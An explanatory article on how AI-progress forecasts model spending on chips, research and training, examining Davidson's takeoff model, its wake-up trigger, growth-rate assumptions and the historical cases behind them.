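# Endogenous and exogenous investment in AI forecasting: how models decide what will be spent on chips, research and training

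## How spending enters a forecast of AI progress

Developers have made AI systems more capable largely by training them with more computation, which costs money. A forecast of AI progress therefore needs a forecast of how much companies, investors and governments will spend on chips, research and training runs over time. Investment is exogenous if the modeller sets its path outside the model, regardless of what the actors in the model would gain from it, and endogenous if the model derives it from those actors' goals, expected returns and constraints.

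Suppose a firm spends $100 million this year on developing AI. A modeller who treats its budget as exogenous might assume growth of 20% a year, which gives $120 million next year and $144 million the year after. A modeller who treats the budget as endogenous has to know how much revenue the spending brings in. If revenue is 20 times the square root of spending, with both in millions of dollars, each extra dollar spent brings in less than the one before. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens at $100 million.

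If a government takes a quarter of the firm's revenue in tax, the last dollar spent returns a dollar at about $56 million, so the endogenous budget falls to that level. If instead a breakthrough doubles what any given amount of spending earns, the endogenous budget rises to $400 million. The exogenous budget is $120 million next year in both cases, unless the modeller changes it by hand. The choice matters for forecasting because a fixed path does not show how investment would react to a tax, a disappointing generation of models or a sudden advance, and so misses any effect those events have on AI progress through spending.

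A fixed spending path requires less knowledge, since nobody has to estimate the revenue curve. An endogenous model is only as good as its account of what actors want and expect. *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which an imagined planner chooses investment. It could be extended to study taxes and subsidies, but its developers at the research group Epoch AI present its results as conditional on its assumptions and consider its numbers much less reliable than its qualitative patterns.

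Economists make the same distinction in theories of growth. In CORE Econ's textbook unit *Uneven development on a global scale*, growth is endogenous when it comes from farms' decisions to invest some of their grain as capital. The unit treats growth from technological progress and learning by doing as exogenous because it does not come from those decisions.

### Effective compute

Many AI forecasts measure progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Physical computation is counted in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute per FLOP doubles.

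Tom Davidson used this measure in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how long the world would have between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His starting point is an identity:

Effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP/$ × dollars spent on computation

FLOP/$, the number of operations that one dollar buys, measures hardware quality. GATE assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, or roughly 10^18 a year per dollar. Large clusters cost more per operation because they also need staff, cooling, power and fast connections between chips.

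Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP/$ and software efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In an example from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP/$ at 40% and software efficiency at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110% a year. At that rate, it takes about 13 years to increase by a factor of one million.

In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimates that the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year in the decade before the report. Higher spending supplied about 0.5 of that, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computation 0.1. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute to train than AI able to do 20% of them. At the earlier pace, closing that gap would take four years. It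 would take eight years if spending on training stopped growing and the other two factors continued as before.

### Where the money goes

That last calculation is too generous, since improving algorithms and making computation cheaper also cost money. Spending enters the identity through all three factors. Buying and running chips raises the dollars term directly, hardware research raises FLOP/$, and software research raises the efficiency of algorithms. GATE has the same three channels.

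Developers use computation to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. The identity covers only one of these uses. Training is a fixed cost, because a developer can copy a trained model any number of times, while inference costs money every time the model runs. A forecast of AI's economic effects has to track both, because a model that can do a job replaces few workers if there are too few chips to run it.

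A better algorithm makes every existing chip more productive, whereas a better chip design improves only the chips bought afterwards. In GATE, the total stock of effective compute therefore grows at the rate of software improvement, plus new chip purchases as a share of the stock, minus the rate at which hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. GATE puts this depreciation at around 30% a year. If new chips add less than that to an economy's computing capacity in a year, its physical capacity shrinks, and only better software can make up the loss.

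### Instantaneous and annual growth rates

Davidson gives all his growth rates as instantaneous rates, the g in the continuous growth formula e^(gt), rather than annual rates, the g in (1 + g)^t. He prefers instantaneous rates because only they add up exactly when growing factors are multiplied together. If three factors grow at annual rates of 30%, 40% and 40%, their product grows by 155% in a year, well above the sum of 110%.

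For small numbers the two conventions nearly agree. For large ones they come far apart:

| Instantaneous rate | Growth over one year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 13.9 years | 0.02 |
| 17% | 19% | 4.1 years | 0.07 |
| 22% | 25% | 3.2 years | 0.10 |
| 72% | 105% | 1.0 years | 0.31 |
| 110% | 200% | 0.6 years | 0.48 |

The conversion between continuous growth rates and annual multiples is easy to get wrong. The summary on the Open Philanthropy site gives the growth of one component of training spending as both about threefold a year and a rate of 72%. A continuous rate of 72% only about doubles a quantity in a year, and tripling it takes about 110%. Over two years, spending would grow about fourfold at 72% and ninefold at 110%.

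Recent measurements of software progress are high enough that instantaneous and annual growth rates differ substantially. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training efficiency therefore grew at an instantaneous rate of about 94% a year, which is equivalent to an annual rate of 155%.

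### How research spending becomes better technology

Most of these models use semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones set out in 1995, to estimate how much research budgets improve chips and algorithms. In this theory, research drives technical progress, and each further improvement takes more research than the last. Davidson reduces the theory to a rule that FLOP/$ or software efficiency doubles r times each time cumulative research input doubles, where r is the returns to research. Technology therefore grows r times as fast as cumulative input.

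The rule follows from an assumption about the pace of discovery. Let A be the level of technology and I the research input in a given year, and suppose that

dA/dt = θ × I × A^φ

where θ is a constant and φ describes how existing technology affects further work. Solving the equation makes A proportional, in the long run, to cumulative research input raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), and that exponent is r. If φ were 1, a constant research budget would yield a constant percentage improvement for ever. Cunningham and colleagues report that the empirical value is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

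Each doubling of output takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it, so the research needed grows faster when r is smaller. With r at 5, roughly Davidson's figure for hardware, each doubling takes 15% more research than the last. With r at 1.25, his figure for software, it takes 74% more. Many versions of the model add a penalty for crowding, so that twice the researchers in one year make less than twice the progress. In GATE and Davidson's model, progress also slows as technology nears its physical limits.

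Steady progress therefore needs growing budgets. If the world spent the same sum on chip research every year, the cumulative total would rise by a smaller percentage each year, and so would FLOP/$. More generally, Jones (2022) finds that the long-run growth rate is the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. Much of a forecast based on this theory thus depends on the spending path that the forecaster supplies.

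*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard 2025 models of AI progress measure research in a single unit of efficiency, so they cannot distinguish AI that does the same work more cheaply from AI that can do new kinds of work.

### Annual spending and the accumulated total

The rule concerns cumulative input, while budgets are annual. A sudden change in annual spending therefore changes the cumulative total slowly. The total's growth rate is this year's spending divided by everything spent so far.

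Suppose annual and cumulative spending have both been growing at 5%, so this year's spending is 5% of the total. If annual spending starts growing at 17%, the total is still growing at only 5.6% a year later. On Davidson's figures, the total's growth rate passes 10% after about eight years. With r at 5, FLOP/$ grows five times as fast as the total, so it would eventually grow at 85% a year and double in less than ten months. For the first few years, though, it would keep doubling roughly every three years.

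The shape of the spending path matters as well as its growth rate. If annual spending doubled overnight, the growth rate of cumulative spending would jump from 5% to 10%. Davidson thinks such a jump in spending is plausible and suspects that his hardware forecast is a little slow without it, though he doubts that the research sector could use so much new money well.

Chips also have a flow, the number that factories make in a year, and a stock, the number in use. The lag is shorter for chips because old ones drop out of the stock within a few years, so recent purchases make up most of it, whereas past research never wears out in these models.

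### Endogenous growth with exogenous spending

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a guide to the simulation behind Davidson's report, calls the simulation "an endogenous economic growth model". Technology is endogenous in the model because it improves in response to research, but the decision to pay for that research is not. Davidson lists the omission of actors' incentives to invest among the model's limitations, and says the model instead uses "hacky assumptions" about how spending changes before and after the world wakes up to AI's potential.

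Some spending in the Full Takeoff Model responds to events. Training budgets are a share of world output, so if AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7%, training budgets grow four percentage points faster. The wake-up comes when AI can automate a certain fraction of tasks. But both responses follow fixed rules. Nobody in the model compares the cost of a training run with what it would earn, so a tax on AI revenue would not change the rules.

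Other models often use the same combination. In the growth model of *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a research sector generates new technology, while fixed parameters set how much the economy saves and how much of its effort goes to research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers AI systems that do the research. The amount of AI labour is computation multiplied by software efficiency, so better software means more AI researchers, who improve the software further. The paper treats computation as effectively constant, on the grounds that it would grow much more slowly than efficiency. Progress can then accelerate without extra spending on chips, provided that ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

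Cunningham and colleagues also begin with computation fixed, and later add a loop in which higher economic output pays for more of it. Such a loop makes spending depend on results, but that alone does not make investment endogenous in the sense used here. A model could reinvest a constant 2% of output every year, whether or not that was worthwhile. In *GATE*, a planner chooses the level of investment by weighing consumption today against chips, research and other capital that would allow more consumption later.

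## Spending set in advance, with a "wake-up" step

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when developers would be able to train AI that transforms the economy. Her report, Bio Anchors, uses comparisons with biological systems such as the human brain to estimate how much computation this would take with 2020 algorithms. It then projects when the effective compute of the largest training run will reach that amount.

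Bio Anchors fixes spending on the largest training run in advance. In Cotra's best guess, as Davidson describes it in *Takeoff speeds report*, this spending grows at 28% a year, doubling every two and a half years, until one run costs 1% of US GDP, or about $200 billion. After that it grows at 3% a year. FLOP/$ and software efficiency each grow at about 28% a year as well, so effective compute grows at 84% a year until spending reaches 1% of GDP and at 59% afterwards. An effective compute gap of four orders of magnitude would take 11 years to cross at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one.

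Davidson expects the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion, in line with Cotra's projection. Growing at 28% a year, spending would take another 14 years to reach the $200 billion ceiling. It would not get there sooner even if an AI system earned trillions of dollars in the meantime, because the projection does not link budgets to what AI can do. Some recent models, including *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, still fix computation in advance.

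Davidson kept most of Cotra's framework but let spending accelerate once people see what AI is worth. In his summary on the Open Philanthropy site, his median date for AI that can automate all cognitive tasks is 2043 with Cotra's distribution of training requirements, while hers is 2053. He estimates that faster growth in the share of world output spent on one training run brings the date forward by about two years. Early AI systems, which speed up research and economic growth in his model but not in hers, bring it forward by about six.

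### The trigger

The Full Takeoff Model moves forward in short time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and looks up how many tasks an AI trained with that much compute could automate. In the best-guess scenario, 10^32 FLOP of effective compute is enough to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10^36 is enough to automate all of them. The model then calculates the growth in spending, FLOP/$ and software efficiency before the next step.

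In Davidson's model, investment grows at roughly its recent pace until AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, when the world "wakes up" and investment grows faster. The model weights tasks by what people earned from doing them in 2020. The Open Philanthropy summary puts total earnings at about half of a $100 trillion world economy, so 6% corresponds to work worth about $3 trillion a year. But a footnote in the same summary gives the trigger as 3%, or about $1.5 trillion.

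Davidson expects investment to accelerate because he thinks AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output even before it can do every cognitive task, while investment in AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions when he wrote. AI companies could reinvest their revenue, or impressive demonstrations could attract outside investors. He models neither process and estimates only the overall growth rate.

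A critic who worked through the model's code found that the trigger can move because the code derives the training requirement for every level of automation from the requirement for full automation and the effective compute gap. Automating 20% of tasks takes the full requirement divided by the gap, and automating 5% takes the full requirement divided by gap^(9.5/7). On Davidson's best guesses, 5% automation needs about 10^30.6 FLOP.

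Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training than he thought, while the requirement for 20% automation stays the same. The gap grows from 10^4 to 10^7, and the requirement for 5% automation falls to 10^29.5, about a twelfth of what it was. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier, even though the new evidence was only about hard tasks. When the critic rewrote the code so that early requirements depended only on the 20% level, the effect disappeared. The date of wake-up therefore depends partly on how the model fills in a curve between a few guesses.

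### Growth rates and ceilings

The following table gives the main rates from *Takeoff speeds report* and the summary. All are instantaneous rates.

| Quantity | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware research | about 4% | 17% | 1% or 3% of world output |
| Spending on software research | 20% | 25% | a fixed share of world output |
| World spending on compute | about 20% until 2030 | 22% | 10% or 30% of world output |
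| Share of the world's compute in the largest training run | about 55% until 2030, then 0% | 72–75% or 110% | about 10% of the world's compute |

The research rates cover human labour and ordinary equipment, and the model adds the work of AI systems separately. The early rates in the last two rows follow from Davidson's rough estimate that, between 2022 and 2030, world spending on chips for AI grows fivefold and spending on the largest training run grows 400-fold. He assumes that from 2030 until wake-up, training runs grow only as fast as the world's total computation.

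Wake-up therefore changes some kinds of spending much more than others. The growth rate of hardware research spending roughly quadruples, and the largest training run's share of the world's chips starts rising again. Spending on software research and world spending on compute grow only slightly faster than before. Davidson based the rates after wake-up on cases such as wartime munitions production and the expansion of chipmakers, and he calls his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

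The 22% figure for world spending on compute is a growth rate for the number of chips. Davidson expects that after wake-up, the speed at which companies can design and manufacture chips will limit compute, rather than buyers' willingness to pay. He ignores the rise in chip prices that strong demand would cause, so spending in dollars could grow faster than 22% a year even if chip production matched his forecast.

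Davidson's drafts give different figures for how fast the largest run's share grows. The summary gives both 72% and threefold growth. The full report is also inconsistent, estimating that the share could grow tenfold every two years, or about 110% a year, but using 75% in its totals. The lower figure fits his other results. Adding 75% for the share, 22% for world spending on compute, 31% for software and about 23% for hardware gives 151% a year, or roughly the 0.7 orders of magnitude a year that he reports for the period just after wake-up.

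The ceilings also differ between drafts. In the full report, Davidson first says that world spending on compute stops rising at 10% of world output, then explains why he chose 30%. One training run can use about a tenth of the world's compute, so its cost would stop rising at 1% or 3% of output. He justifies these ceilings by comparing them with wages, which make up about 60% of GDP. If AI does the work of human brains, he reasons, the world might pay a similar share to rent the chips it runs on, minus an allowance for other costs. The choice of ceiling matters little because AI in the simulations can usually do all cognitive tasks before spending gets that high.

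The full report caps spending on hardware research at 3% of world output, while the summary gives the cap as 1%. Spending that starts at $70 billion a year and grows 17% a year takes about 20 years to reach the higher cap and about 15 to reach the lower one. Both periods are longer than most of the takeoffs the model produces.

### Room to scale up one training run

A developer can train a larger model by using more of the world's existing chips, even if the total supply doesn't grow. To see how far this could go, Davidson commissioned an estimate of the world's computing capacity from Drew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, the world's separate graphics processors, the kind of chip most used for AI, could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year of running non-stop. Adding less powerful processors, such as those in phones,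 raises the total to about 2 × 10^29. Davidson warns that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten.

He thinks one training run could realistically use about 10% of a year's capacity, for example by occupying 30% of the world's chips for four months. That allows a run of between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest publicly known run in July 2022 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so runs could grow by three to four orders of magnitude.

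As training runs grow faster than the world's supply of computation, the largest run has less room to increase its share of that supply. If spending on the largest run rises 400-fold by 2030 and world spending on chips rises fivefold, the run's share rises 80-fold. That uses up about two orders of magnitude of the room and leaves one to two. The model's median for the remaining room is about one order of magnitude, because the model counts only separate graphics processors.

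In Davidson's toy model, a simple calculation that leaves out automation, the rising share covers one order of magnitude of the gap. Everything else (more chips, better chips and better software) covers about 0.4 a year. A gap of four orders of magnitude therefore takes 3 ÷ 0.4, or about eight years. The same arithmetic shows how much the disputed growth rate of the share matters:

| Effective compute gap | Room to raise the share | Years if the share grows at 75% | Years if it grows at 110% |
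|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 1 order of magnitude | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 2 orders of magnitude | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 1 order of magnitude | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 2 orders of magnitude | 2.8 | 2.3 |

How far the share can rise changes the time needed to cross a wide gap by two years or more, while how fast it rises changes that time by half a year at most. If the share can rise by one order of magnitude, it reaches its ceiling long before the crossing ends, so how fast it rises has no effect.

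Davidson's range for the growth rate, from about 55% to 450% a year, is much wider than the table shows. The share grew at about 150% a year between 2012 and 2018, but he expects engineering problems, such as training efficiently across many more chips, to slow further growth. At the top of his range, a developer could scale up a hundredfold in a year. He imagines a large company buying most of a year's output from TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips, or from Nvidia, which designs them. If the effective compute gap were only two orders of magnitude, that purchase could be enough for AI to cross it in about a year.

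Davidson therefore argues that developers who scale up early use up the room for rapid scaling while AI is still weak, so they cannot make a sudden jump later, when it would be more dangerous. He does not conclude that they should scale up early, because larger training runs today might trigger the wake-up sooner and leave less time to prepare.

### The delay in hardware progress

If spending has been growing at 5% a year, accumulated hardware research is 20 times annual spending, so after a switch to 17% growth the total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. What a developer can buy after those eight years depends on the whole path of spending. The table below uses returns to research of 5 and leaves out physical limits and the crowding penalty.

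| Annual spending on hardware research | Increase in FLOP/$ after eight years |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 5% | 7-fold |
| Switches to 17% growth | 22-fold |
| Doubles at once, then grows at 5% | 31-fold |
| Doubles at once, then grows at 17% | 140-fold |

A one-time doubling of spending, with no faster growth afterwards, adds more to total spending over eight years than a permanent switch to 17% growth, because the early money has longer to accumulate. The Full Takeoff Model includes only the change in growth rate.

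A slowdown in spending also takes time to have its full effect. Spending on hardware research grew at about 10% a year in earlier decades but only about 4% recently, so growth in the accumulated total is still slowing. The model therefore predicts that hardware progress will keep slowing until wake-up, even if budgets keep growing at the current rate. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that he might have reached the opposite conclusion if he had counted only research on chips designed for AI, a younger and faster-growing field.

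Software research has almost no such delay in the model. Spending on it had been growing at 20% a year, so accumulated spending is only five times annual spending, and wake-up raises the growth rate by just five percentage points. Davidson assumes that the accumulated total then grows at 25%, which, with returns of 1.25, makes software efficiency grow at 31%.

### Results

The Full Takeoff Model adds constraints that the toy model leaves out, such as the time needed to build chip factories, the gradual growth of the chip stock and the crowding penalty in research. With these constraints, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 12 years instead of about 8 if AI contributes nothing to research or the economy. If AI contributes to both, it takes about 5 years, according to the Open Philanthropy summary.

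Davidson uses a simple calculation to explain why automation speeds up progress by a factor of about 2.5. Let x be the distance left to full automation, starting at 1 and ending at 0. Without help from AI, progress runs at a constant speed of 1, so the last 80% of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. If AI raises the speed to 1/x, progress accelerates as x shrinks, and the last 80% takes 0.8² ÷ 2, or 0.32 units. That is 2.5 times faster, close to the full simulation's result.

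Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from ranges around his best guesses. The median takeoff was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is below five years partly because he rejected combinations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortens the median takeoff by roughly another year. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a slightly different median of 3.6 years.

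### Why the investment rates matter less than other parameters

Davidson also moved each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. In the Open Philanthropy summary he lists the seven that affect takeoff speed most:

- the effective compute needed for full automation
- the size of the effective compute gap
- the penalty for crowding in research
- the returns to software research
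- how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
- how far the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back research
- how far giving AI more time to think can replace training.

The list includes no growth rate of investment, and the toy model helps to explain why. Davidson would be surprised if the number of chips grew by less than 10% or more than 40% a year after wake-up. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, crossing takes about nine years at the slower rate and six at the faster one. By contrast, his range for the gap itself, from one to eight orders of magnitude, gives crossing times from under two years to more than 17.

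Automation also makes human investment less important as takeoff proceeds. Davidson finds that automation's effect on chips and software becomes significant, relative to that of rising human investment, once AI can do about a quarter of cognitive tasks. Its effect on spending on computation becomes significant once AI can do about 45%.

Still, changing one rate at a time understates how much investment matters. Davidson expects the rates to move together, since a world that spends heavily on chips will probably spend heavily on software too, and he assumes a strong correlation between them in his random simulations. The toy model's eight years would become ten if growth in both the number of chips and software research were at the bottom of his plausible ranges, and little more than five if both were at the top.

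The test also keeps the same spending rule. It shows what happens if investment grows somewhat faster or slower after wake-up, but not if investors lose patience and cut their budgets.

### Feedback from economic growth

In the Full Takeoff Model, training budgets are shares of world output, so they rise with it. In Davidson's best-guess setup, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by two to eight, and a training budget that stayed at the same share would rise by the same factor.

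This effect is small at first and then becomes very large. The Open Philanthropy summary gives median doubling times for world output at several points before full automation. Converting them into growth rates, and subtracting the 3% that the model assumes without AI, shows how much the feedback adds to the growth of training budgets:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of world output | Added growth in training budgets |
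|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 years | 5 percentage points |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 26 percentage points |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 96 percentage points |

Two years before full automation, economic growth already adds more to training budgets than the scheduled 22% growth in world spending on compute. Davidson believes these rates of economic growth are too high, because the model lets companies deploy AI as soon as it is capable enough. Delays in deployment would weaken the feedback.

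The feedback makes the spending path partly endogenous, but budgets follow total output rather than the return on AI investment. If competition drove AI companies' profits to zero while their products doubled world output, their training budgets in the model would still double.

### Arguments for a fixed schedule

Davidson's assumption about chip supply is the best economic justification for a spending schedule set in advance. If the speed of building factories limits the world's computation, and buyers would pay for more, then a moderate change in expected profits does not change how many chips get made. A forecaster can then study how fast factories expand without knowing what each investor expects to earn. The argument fails before wake-up, when demand is weaker, and it would fail afterwards if AI companies could not raise enough money to buy all the chips factories could produce.

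A schedule is also easy to inspect and change. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers enter their own parameters for the Full Takeoff Model on a website. Someone who thinks that hardware research will grow at 30% rather than 17% can type in the new number and see how the results change. In a model that derives investment from goals and expectations, the same person would have to work out which beliefs or preferences produce 30% growth. A reviewer quoted with Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* called the Full Takeoff Model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

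The spending rule is simple, but the model has sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay raises the worry that forecasters with so many choices tend to revise their inputs until the result looks reasonable. An open schedule lets readers see those choices, but they still have to judge whether the numbers are right.

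A commenter objected that Davidson relied on semi-endogenous growth theory, which they said had little empirical support. Davidson replied that he knew of no better way to predict what research spending would achieve. He used wide ranges for the returns to research because the historical relationship might not last. If budgets keep growing at their historical rate, the theory gives the same forecast as extending past trends, and it predicts faster progress only if budgets grow faster. His answer defends the link from research to technology, but it also makes the forecast depend more heavily on the spending path.

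### Arguments against it

A single wake-up date is a simplification. The model's best guess was around 2034, which *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* said "feels way too conservative" even then. The essay describes waking up as a gradual process that had already begun but was still far short of a wartime effort. An earlier date would only partly solve the problem. If investors react to each new product, spending accelerates in several stages, and part of the increase that the model places after wake-up has already happened by the time AI can do 6% of tasks.

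Spending in the Full Takeoff Model also cannot fall. After the wake-up, the share of output that goes into AI rises until it reaches a ceiling. The critic who examined the code describes a scenario the model therefore cannot produce, in which some tasks are easy to automate but a shortage of good data holds up the rest. Investors might respond to the disappointing results by putting less money into AI, which would delay full automation even if it did not need an enormous amount of computation.

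This matters for one of Davidson's main conclusions, that a slower takeoff means earlier full automation if the difficulty of full automation stays the same. He reasons that a wide gap puts useful AI within reach sooner, which then attracts money and speeds up research. The critic points out that the conclusion holds only if whatever slows the takeoff doesn't change the other parameters. Obstacles that make AI hard to use could both slow the takeoff and reduce investment, which would delay full automation.

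The most basic objection is that the model leaves out firms' profit incentives. A commenter asked Davidson how falling prices and unemployment would affect these incentives as AI automated more tasks. His model accounts for falling prices when it calculates output. For example, if AI multiplied the number of therapists by 100, therapy would become much cheaper, and the industry's value would rise by far less than a factor of 100. But the model does not connect those prices to what AI companies earn or decide to invest. Davidson called the omission of firms' incentives "a significant weakness" of his report, and said that Epoch AI was working on a model in which investors maximise future profits.

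Davidson also said the omission could make his forecast too fast. AI companies might not capture enough of the value they create to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many people had recognised AI's potential. In the toy model, holding spending on the largest run constant removes both the growth in its share of the world's chips and the 22% growth in the number of chips. Better hardware and software would then cover about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 13 years to cross instead of eight. Davidson's slides give eight years for constant spending, but they use the faster software progress of the previous decade. Even the 13-year figure depends on research budgets growing on schedule, which is doubtful if the companies paying for much of that research cannot finance a larger training run.

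## The historical cases used to set growth rates

Davidson bases his growth rates for the period after wake-up on past episodes of rapid expansion by industries or governments. In *Takeoff speeds report*, he uses wartime factories, post-war laboratories and recent chip companies to estimate how fast the world could expand chip production and hardware research if it tried as hard as it could. None of these cases is a close match, so he calls the results "wild guesses".

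### Chip production

Davidson's estimate for chip production uses four main cases, each of which he turns into a rough range for growth after wake-up. All rates are instantaneous.

| Case | Growth rate | Period | Range Davidson draws from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6% and 18% | 2012–20 and 2018–20 | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14% and 29% | 2011–21 and 2019–21 | 15–30% |
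| Munitions production | mostly 20–45%, up to 80% in the US | Second World War | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory | 14–35% | building times of five and two years | 10–25% |

He considers semiconductor revenue the least informative, because weak demand held it back and he expects demand to be much higher after wake-up. The 18% figure might be closer to how fast the industry can grow when it tries, or it might reflect a brief rise in demand that factories did not meet by making more chips.

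TSMC could grow faster than the industry by taking customers and engineers from its rivals, which the industry as a whole cannot do. Its staff grew only 8% a year between 2009 and 2020, and Davidson doubts that output could grow 30% a year for long without faster hiring. But he estimates that its capital spending grew 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, which suggests that TSMC was adding capacity as well as raising prices.

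The range for factories assumes that the number of factories can double in the time it takes to build one, as if the staff of every existing factory could build another and train people to run it. Davidson thinks this is aggressive. If the industry could build only one new factory for every two it already had, and each took three years to build, the number of factories would grow by 14% a year instead of 23%.

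He also looked at the market for AI chips, which was growing at about 30% a year. He gave that rate little weight because AI chips were probably taking factory space from other chips, and that kind of growth has to slow once AI chips make up most of the industry's output.

To get his central estimate, Davidson drops semiconductor revenue and averages the midpoints of the other three ranges:

(22.5% + 25% + 17.5%) ÷ 3 ≈ 22%

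Two of his choices affect this result. His ranges for munitions and factories are lower than the raw figures, and averaging the midpoints of the raw figures would give 26%. He also left semiconductor revenue out of the average, and making only the change of including it would lower the result to 19%. Making both changes gives 23%, so the two choices nearly cancel out.

Each of the three cases could be too high for its own reason: TSMC took business from rivals, munitions makers refitted existing factories, and the calculation for chip factories assumes very fast replication. If so, the errors all go in the same direction, and averaging the cases would not cancel them as it could with independent measurements of the same thing. The main counterargument is that demand for chips after wake-up could be stronger than any TSMC has experienced.

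### Munitions production year by year

Wartime munitions production is the best evidence of how fast output can grow when governments will buy everything factories can make. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, reprints estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the US War Production Board. Goldsmith valued each year's output at 1944 American prices, so wartime inflation does not exaggerate the growth.

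| Country | Output in 1940 ($ billion) | Output in 1944 ($ billion) | Average growth, 1940–44 | Fastest year | Growth, 1943–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 42 | 83% | 149% | 10% |
| Japan | 1 | 6 | 45% | 69% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 3.5 | 11 | 29% | 62% | 0% |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 16 | 29% | 53% | 13% |
| Germany | 6 | 17 | 26% | 46% | 23% |

The averages agree with Davidson's range, but growth was very uneven. Output jumped early in the war in most countries, and growth had slowed everywhere by 1944. British production tripled in three years and then stopped growing. At a constant 22%, production would triple in about five years and reach almost six times its starting level after eight. A constant rate based on the wartime average is therefore too slow for the first few years and may be too fast after that.

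The American figure mostly reflects a tiny starting point. The United States made about $0.3 billion of munitions a year in the late 1930s, an eighth of what Germany made. American output grew at about 130% a year between 1940 and 1942. Growth fell to 37% a year between 1942 and 1944, once the country had a large arms industry, and that rate was within the range of the other countries.

Spare capacity also mattered. Harrison points out that Germany began to rearm when many workers were unemployed, so it could make more weapons without making less of anything else. The Soviet economy was already short of labour, so it had to take resources from households. Chipmakers would probably be closer to the Soviet case, since few of the engineers they need are out of work.

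### Hardware research

For research budgets, Davidson looks at American government programmes after the Second World War and at companies whose products were in high demand, including ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

| Case | Growth in research spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US defence research | 15% | 1950–62 |
| US civilian research | 17% | 1950–66 |
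| US space research | 36% | 1954–66 |
| All US federal research | 11% | 1937–53 |
| ASML | 17% | 2016–21 |
| Nvidia | 19% and 14% | 2016–21 and 2005–21 |
| TSMC | 4–5% | recent years |

Space research started from almost nothing. Growth of 36% a year for 12 years multiplies a budget by 75. The semiconductor industry was already spending about $70 billion a year on research when Davidson wrote, so the same growth would have taken its spending above $5 trillion, more than twice what the whole world spent on all research.

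Civilian research covers many fields, and Davidson suspects that total research grew more slowly. He has little confidence in the 11% figure for all federal research, but other evidence supports it. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* quotes the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, who report that federal research funding rose twentyfold between 1940 and 1964, or about 12% a year.

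ASML and Nvidia increased their research spending almost as fast as the post-war American government did, while TSMC's research budget grew no faster than an ordinary research budget. TSMC met the demand for its chips mainly by spending more on factories and equipment. Davidson derives a growth rate of about 20% from these companies, but the average for the three between 2016 and 2021 is closer to 13%.

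Davidson's most extreme case is research on Covid-19, where the number of papers rose almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. The disease was new, so the count started near zero, and many of the authors were scientists from other fields who probably contributed less than specialists. The case provides no growth rate for budgets, and Davidson uses it only as evidence that scientists are able and willing to change subjects quickly.

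For a more ordinary comparison, he cites estimates that research inputs in a range of fields grew by 2% to 10% a year. He expects hardware research to grow by at least 10% a year after wake-up.

Davidson draws a range of 10–30% from the government programmes and about 20% from the companies, then picks 17% because it looks reasonable beside them, without using a formula. He would be surprised by growth below 8%, because 8% is common for a research field, or above 35%, because even space research barely grew faster than that.

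Davidson also converts a doubling time incorrectly. He expects research spending to double about every 3.5 years and gives this as a growth rate of 17%, but doubling that fast takes a continuous rate of 20%. At 17%, spending doubles in 4.1 years. With the 20% rate, FLOP/$ would eventually grow about 15 percentage points a year faster.

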